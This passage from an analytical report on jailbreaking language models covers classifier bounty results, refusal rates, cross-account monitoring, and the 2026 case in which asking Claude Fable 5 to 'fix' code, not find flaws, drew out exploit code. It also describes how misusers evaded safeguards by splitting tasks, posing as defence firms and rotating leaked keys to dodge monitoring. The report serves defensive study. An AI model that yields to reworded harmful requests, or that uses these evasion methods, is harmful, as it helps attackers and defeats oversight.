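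The paper correctly reports that the exchange classifier had less than half as many weaknesses per query as the older design, but this comparison alone can't rule out luck. Only two weaknesses were found in the exchange classifier. If the designs were equally strong and the 15 weaknesses fell at random among the 921,000 queries, about four would be expected among the exchange classifier's 226,000 queries, and there would be two or fewer about 25% of the time.

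The evidence is stronger when the three newer designs are combined. They had 8 weaknesses in 993,000 queries, compared with about 19 expected at the older rate. By the same reasoning, a result at least this favourable would occur by chance about 4% of the time. Even this figure treats every query as a separate trial, although one skilled participant may send thousands of related queries and find several weaknesses. The numbers are far too small to show which of the three newer designs is strongest.

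In the bounties for the last two designs, Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants sample questions with their scoring guides. These changes probably made the attackers more effective. If so, the newer designs improved by more than the table shows.

Discovery times are also hard to interpret because they include only the people who succeeded. Four attacks on the oldest design got answers to all eight questions, and their finders reported an average of 27 hours of work. The only such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours. The one serious weakness in the final system took 30 hours to find and did not extend to all eight questions. Participants spent about 1,736 hours on the final system altogether, so 30 hours is a poor guide to how long a typical attacker would need.

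### Refusals and cost

Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025 and found that it would have blocked 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000. Ordinary users would rarely notice blocking at that rate, which is far below the 44% that a prototype refused.

The paper compares the 0.05% refusal rate with the previous year's 0.38%. That overstates the improvement a little, because Anthropic's more recent build of the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic. Both intermediate designs also refused slightly less than the final one. The saving in computation is clearer, since the final system uses about a fortieth as much as the exchange classifier, and a company therefore has much less reason to leave it off.

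### Experts outside the bounty

No participant in the bounty for the two-stage design found a jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would give. According to a footnote in the paper, experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for this design, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty had run to 569,000 queries, so a lack of attempts can't explain why its participants found no such attack. The experts had different skills and better tools. Cunningham and colleagues report no such jailbreak of the final system, but its bounty was the smallest of the four.

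In February 2026, Davies and colleagues published an automated attack that beat both Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers at low cost. But the attack triggered a very large number of flags, so they recommend monitoring across interactions.

### Monitoring across interactions

A classifier that assesses each exchange separately doesn't take into account how many suspicious prompts an account has already sent. AISI recommends that companies also use "batch-level" monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across traffic. In the simplest form, a company counts how often each account triggers the classifiers and suspends or investigates accounts that trigger them unusually often.

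A low rate of false alarms makes this much more effective. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless prompts, someone who sends 1,000 of them will average half a flag. Assuming that the flags occur independently, the chance of five or more is

$$1 - e^{-0.5}\left(1 + 0.5 + \frac{0.5^2}{2} + \frac{0.5^3}{6} + \frac{0.5^4}{24}\right) \approx 0.02\%$$

or about 1 in 6,000. A search program that collects thousands of flags would be easy to tell apart from such a user. Davies and colleagues worked from accounts that were exempt from bans, and they acknowledge that repeated flags would probably have got an ordinary account banned.

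However, false alarms are not really independent. A toxicologist or biology teacher may set off the classifiers every day and would be wrongly suspended under a simple count of flags. An attacker can also spread the work over many accounts, so monitoring has to compare accounts as well as count flags within each one. Monitoring mainly catches people while they are searching for a jailbreak, and someone who receives a finished one from another person may trigger few flags or none.

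### System cards in 2026

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model, but Fable has additional cybersecurity and biology safeguards so that anyone can use it. Those safeguards are therefore most of what keeps the public from using abilities that Anthropic otherwise reserves for approved organisations.

SC Media reported that a bounty for Fable 5, released in June 2026, drew about 100,000 attempts and 1,000 hours of work. Participants found no universal jailbreaks and two that worked only on particular tasks. Anthropic also ran automated attacks that could last 400 turns and go back a step whenever a safeguard blocked them. These succeeded 5.4% of the time, compared with 56.6% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. Most of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic had seen no successful attacks on more complex and realistic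 ones.

No universal jailbreaks had been found, but a jailbreak technique soon prompted the US export controls that led to the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 later that month, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Poireault reports that the model returned with a new classifier that blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases".

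Fable 5's protection may also have affected more users than one would expect from the 0.05% figure. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says only that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. When they did, the older Opus 4.8 answered instead. A session can contain many queries, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable. Cybersecurity is also harder for a classifier than nerve agents, because a defender looking for flaws in a program does much the same work as an attacker.

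Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September 2026 release reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak of Fable 5.1. The company chose a wider safety margin because the model was better at cybersecurity, and accepted that its classifiers would block some harmless work. Franco's finding that persuasion sometimes drew harmful answers from Fable 5.1 does not contradict the *System Card*, because a judge can rate an answer harmful when it is far below critical severity, and many harmful requests fall outside the subjects that the additional classifiers cover.

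Fable 5.2 followed in November and blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Anthropic says that its safeguards are as strong as before. Both can be true if the classifiers have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. But they would also block fewer requests if they had become more lenient, so the claim depends on how well the new version withstands attempts to break it.

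These results are hard to compare because "universal", "task-specific" and "critical" describe different things, and each company chooses its own questions, attackers and threshold. Tests that treat several companies' models alike are more useful for comparison. The research organisation FAR.AI ran one in July 2026 to measure the cost of jailbreaking four leading models reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that jailbreaking Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300, whereas the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test. Methods for a stronger defence therefore existed at the time, but two of the companies had not put an equally effective one in place.

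### Expert time per jailbreak

The effort needed to jailbreak a model varies enormously between systems and subjects, so public accounts can seem contradictory and still be accurate. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, a red-teamer at the UK institute says that breaking models looks very easy on Twitter and really hard in some company papers.

AISI measures the effort needed to jailbreak a system in hours of expert work. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak that worked on the earlier system across requests about biological misuse. Jailbreaking the later system took more than seven hours and required a new attack. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

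That is about a fortyfold increase, but it comes from only two systems and concerns one of the most heavily defended subjects. AISI found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. The later system's stronger safeguards made a jailbreak harder to find, but once found, it worked about as well as the one for the earlier system.

Outside biological misuse, the institute often found jailbreaks much more easily, even on the same model. Basic, widely available methods still worked on some very recent systems. Progress was also limited for open-weight models, since anyone who downloads one can switch off its classifiers and cheaply remove its refusals, and the developer can't fix a copy that someone else is running.

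More capable models were not reliably safer. AISI compared models' scores on a hard science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and found that capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (*R*² = 0.097). Panfilov and colleagues found a stronger link, but they used automated attackers and mostly tested resistance to persuasion. AISI attributes the strength of safeguards mainly to the effort companies put into them. It warns, much as Wei and colleagues did, that a more capable model can be easier to attack if its defences don't improve with it.

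## Cases reported from public use

The jailbreak with probably the largest consequences so far led the US government to restrict two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, and the company withdrew the general-use one from everyone for nearly three weeks. By the best public accounts, the jailbreak consisted of asking the model to fix some code, and it used no cipher or search program.

### The order of 12 June

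On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards while testing it that week and told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about an unrelated matter, and they encouraged him to take it to the treasury secretary. At least five other companies contacted the administration, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

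The next day, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to act. An export control order from the Commerce Department followed at 5:21 pm Washington time. As Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains, the order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening.

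Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted at the time that the government had published neither the order nor its reasons. Outsiders know about the jailbreak mainly through Anthropic, officials who often spoke anonymously, and one independent expert who read Amazon's report.

### A request to fix code

That expert was Katie Moussouris, the founder of a security company, who had set up the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon. Anthropic showed her the report and asked for her opinion. She describes the experiment in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers asked several models to review code for security problems, using open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused, but it complied when they asked it to fix the code instead.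 They then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts for testing the repairs.

Anthropic's statement of 12 June gives the same basic account, so the wording was as plain as the press reported. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, adds a detail that Moussouris left out. In one case, the model produced not only repairs but also code showing how to exploit a flaw.

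A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, and Kahn (2026), in *'Fix this code'*, points out that an attacker could use the same process to learn where a program is weak. The request to fix the code and the request to find its flaws called for much the same work, but only the second sounded like the start of an attack. OpenAI's researchers had found the same sensitivity to wording in o3. Decoders, character tables and perplexity filters can't catch such requests, because the text isn't disguised.

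Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on these safeguards in the month before the release, and testers inside and outside the company had attacked them for thousands of hours. Amazon's researchers still took only a few days to get past them. This is strong evidence that simple wording can produce behaviour that a developer's safeguards were supposed to block, but weaker evidence that it can unlock a model's most dangerous abilities. The dispute that followed was largely about whether it had done so here.

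### The dispute over its seriousness

Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) describes a post in which David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's side. Sacks said that a trusted partner had bypassed the barrier between Fable 5 and the unrestricted abilities of Mythos, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious almost by definition. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking also says that Anthropic at first dismissed the finding. A source close to the company denies that it refused to resolve the issue.

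Anthropic replied that the flaws were few, minor and already known. It later tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter that made a similar argument. Moussouris denied that the technique was a jailbreak and called it "Defense Oriented Prompting" in a post quoted by Ma (2026) in *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*.

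Anthropic has the stronger argument on the technical question, although it had an obvious interest in playing the finding down and chose the expert who reviewed it. Its comparison with other models is specific enough for outsiders to check. Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities, but they haven't publicly named any that other models lacked. Kahn also notes that the technique, as Moussouris described it, didn't unlock Mythos's distinctive ability to combine several flaws into a complete attack without human help.

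The government's response is a poor guide to how severe the jailbreak was, because relations were already bad. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had learned that a foreign telecommunications company they suspected of ties to China had access to Mythos.

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a "jailbreak". Getting Fable 5 to do work it had just refused counts under the loose definition most studies use, but not under the stricter one Anthropic had applied to Pliny the Liberator's screenshots.

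### The new classifier

Anthropic trained a classifier to recognise the technique, and says the classifier blocks the version in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. On 26 June, the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, which included more than 100 companies and federal agencies according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The export controls ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to warn it quickly about significant jailbreaks.

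Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users found coding tasks more restricted within days. Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. She seems to have been too pessimistic about blocking this particular technique and right about the side effects. The 99% figure covers only the technique that Amazon reported, so it doesn't show how the classifier handles a differently worded request for the same work.

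Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws, according to Anthropic's tests. The new classifier therefore does little to keep those flaws from an attacker. It makes more sense as protection against someone using the same wording on harder code, where Fable 5 might find flaws that Opus 4.8 would miss.

### A draft scale for severity

After the dispute, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks from 0 to 4, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The rating combines four scores:

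- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many different attacks or targets it works on;
- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack;
- how easily someone could discover it.

If the first score is zero, the overall rating is zero, whatever the other scores are. A request to fix code would presumably score high for ease of discovery, since almost anyone might think of it. But if weaker models can do the same work, the attacker gains nothing new and the jailbreak gets the lowest rating. The draft also lists fixing simple or known flaws among the harmless uses that Fable 5's classifiers should allow.

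This supports Anthropic's position in the dispute, as expected of a scale that Anthropic drafted afterwards. The principle of judging a jailbreak by its degree of risk is still sensible, and CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, also argues for it. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a notorious flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before then would have been serious, but today it would rate zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

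But measuring against existing tools can understate risk. If five companies' models could all give an attacker the same dangerous help, a jailbreak of any one would rate zero because the other four were available. The draft partly addresses this by letting assessors raise a rating they think the formula has set too low.

### What attackers do in misuse reports

Amazon's researchers were testers, so their finding shows what an attacker could have done, not what attackers do. Companies' reports on misuse come closer to answering that. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In several of them, people got around Claude's refusals by concealing their purpose in ordinary language:

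| User | Aim | Way around the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian malware developer | Spy on people in Iran | Split the project into harmless-looking web-development tasks |
| Weapons group in northern Yemen | Write guidance software for rockets and missiles | Hid what the software was for and spread the work over many sessions |
| Chinese weapons developer | Specify a system to intercept torpedoes | Posed as a US defence manufacturer |
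| Russian-speaking media operator in the Central African Republic | Score radio staff partly on political criteria | Gave the criteria neutral names after Claude objected |

In a rough comparison from the Iranian case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the developer split the work across later, smaller sessions. The Yemeni group also had many, but not all, of its requests blocked. It later test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why.

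Splitting a task resembles the attacks on Constitutional Classifiers that scattered a request through a longer text. Spreading the fragments over separate sessions makes them harder to detect, because a classifier that reads one exchange at a time may never receive two of them together. The attacker also loses little by splitting the task, since a programmer has to divide a large project into small tasks anyway, and plainly worded tasks should carry little or no jailbreak tax.

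These attackers had the skill to use encodings and search programs but didn't use them. One Russian espionage group built AI agents that checked whether security products could detect its malware and kept rewriting it until they couldn't. Search programs use the same process of trial and feedback to write jailbreaks, but they test against a model's refusals instead of antivirus software. Another group obtained access keys from an AI company's automated testing system by planting instructions in it, though this was prompt injection rather than a jailbreak. The most likely explanation for the attackers' choice is that plain deception worked often enough for their purposes.

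Some attackers also made account monitoring less effective. A French-speaking hacktivist collected access keys that Anthropic's customers had accidentally exposed and rotated among the keys, so that the attacks blended in with the customers' normal traffic. Counting suspicious prompts per account would then lead to the victims first, and the count for any one account might never get very high.

A few public reports describe more elaborate methods. SecurityWeek reported that Pliny the Liberator attributed the disputed results on Fable 5 to several AI agents working together. *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (Townsend, 2026) describes a form of prompt injection, disclosed by a security company in August 2026, in which encrypted instructions got past both models' safeguards. 0DIN, a company that catalogues jailbreaks, says that eleven techniques already in its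 collection worked on Fable 5 within hours of the model's release. Pliny, the security company and 0DIN all had something to gain from publicity, and none of these reports shows that criminals were using the methods.

### The missing count

Public figures on how often people use disguised or machine-written prompts, compared with plain ones, are hard to find. The largest relevant dataset records what people used Claude for, but not how they got it to comply. It comes from *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The study sorted 13,873 observed actions into the categories of a standard catalogue of hacking techniques. The category "Obfuscated Files or Information" applied to 64.7% of the accounts, but it refers to people who wanted Claude's help in hiding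 malicious files from security software, not to disguised prompts.

Collections of jailbreak prompts that people share online can't supply the figure either. The best-known example, the "Do Anything Now" role-play from a 2024 study by Shen and colleagues, is entirely in plain language, and CNAS uses it to explain what a jailbreak is. But people share prompts that are easy to copy or fun to read, and someone with a reliable method for serious crime has good reason not to post it. Even a complete collection of shared prompts would count each one once, however many people had used it.

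Misuse reports have the opposite problem, because they start from what a company noticed. Suppose that a share *p* of attacks use encoded prompts, and that the company detects a fraction *d*<sub>e</sub> of those and *d*<sub>o</sub> of all others. Encoded prompts then make up this share of the attacks it knows about:

$$\frac{p\,d_e}{p\,d_e + (1-p)\,d_o}$$

The share of encoded prompts in a company's records depends on how well it detects them compared with other attacks. If 10% of attacks use encoding and the company detects 20% of those but 60% of the rest, encoded prompts will make up only 3.6% of its records. If the two detection rates are reversed, they will make up 25%. Either case could be realistic, because a classifier that can't read a cipher will miss the request written in it, but a block of strange characters is also easier to spot than a politely worded lie about the user's identity.

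Companies choose which detected cases to publish. Anthropic describes the cases in its September report as notable and novel rather than typical, and Guru and colleagues kept only accounts with enough detail to classify. Almost all the September cases also come from models other than Fable and Mythos. The stronger safeguards on Fable and Mythos may have deterred attackers, or successful attacks on those two models may have gone unnoticed. A company could learn more by classifying a random sample of all the prompts it blocks, although the sample would still leave out disguises that its detectors didn't recognise.
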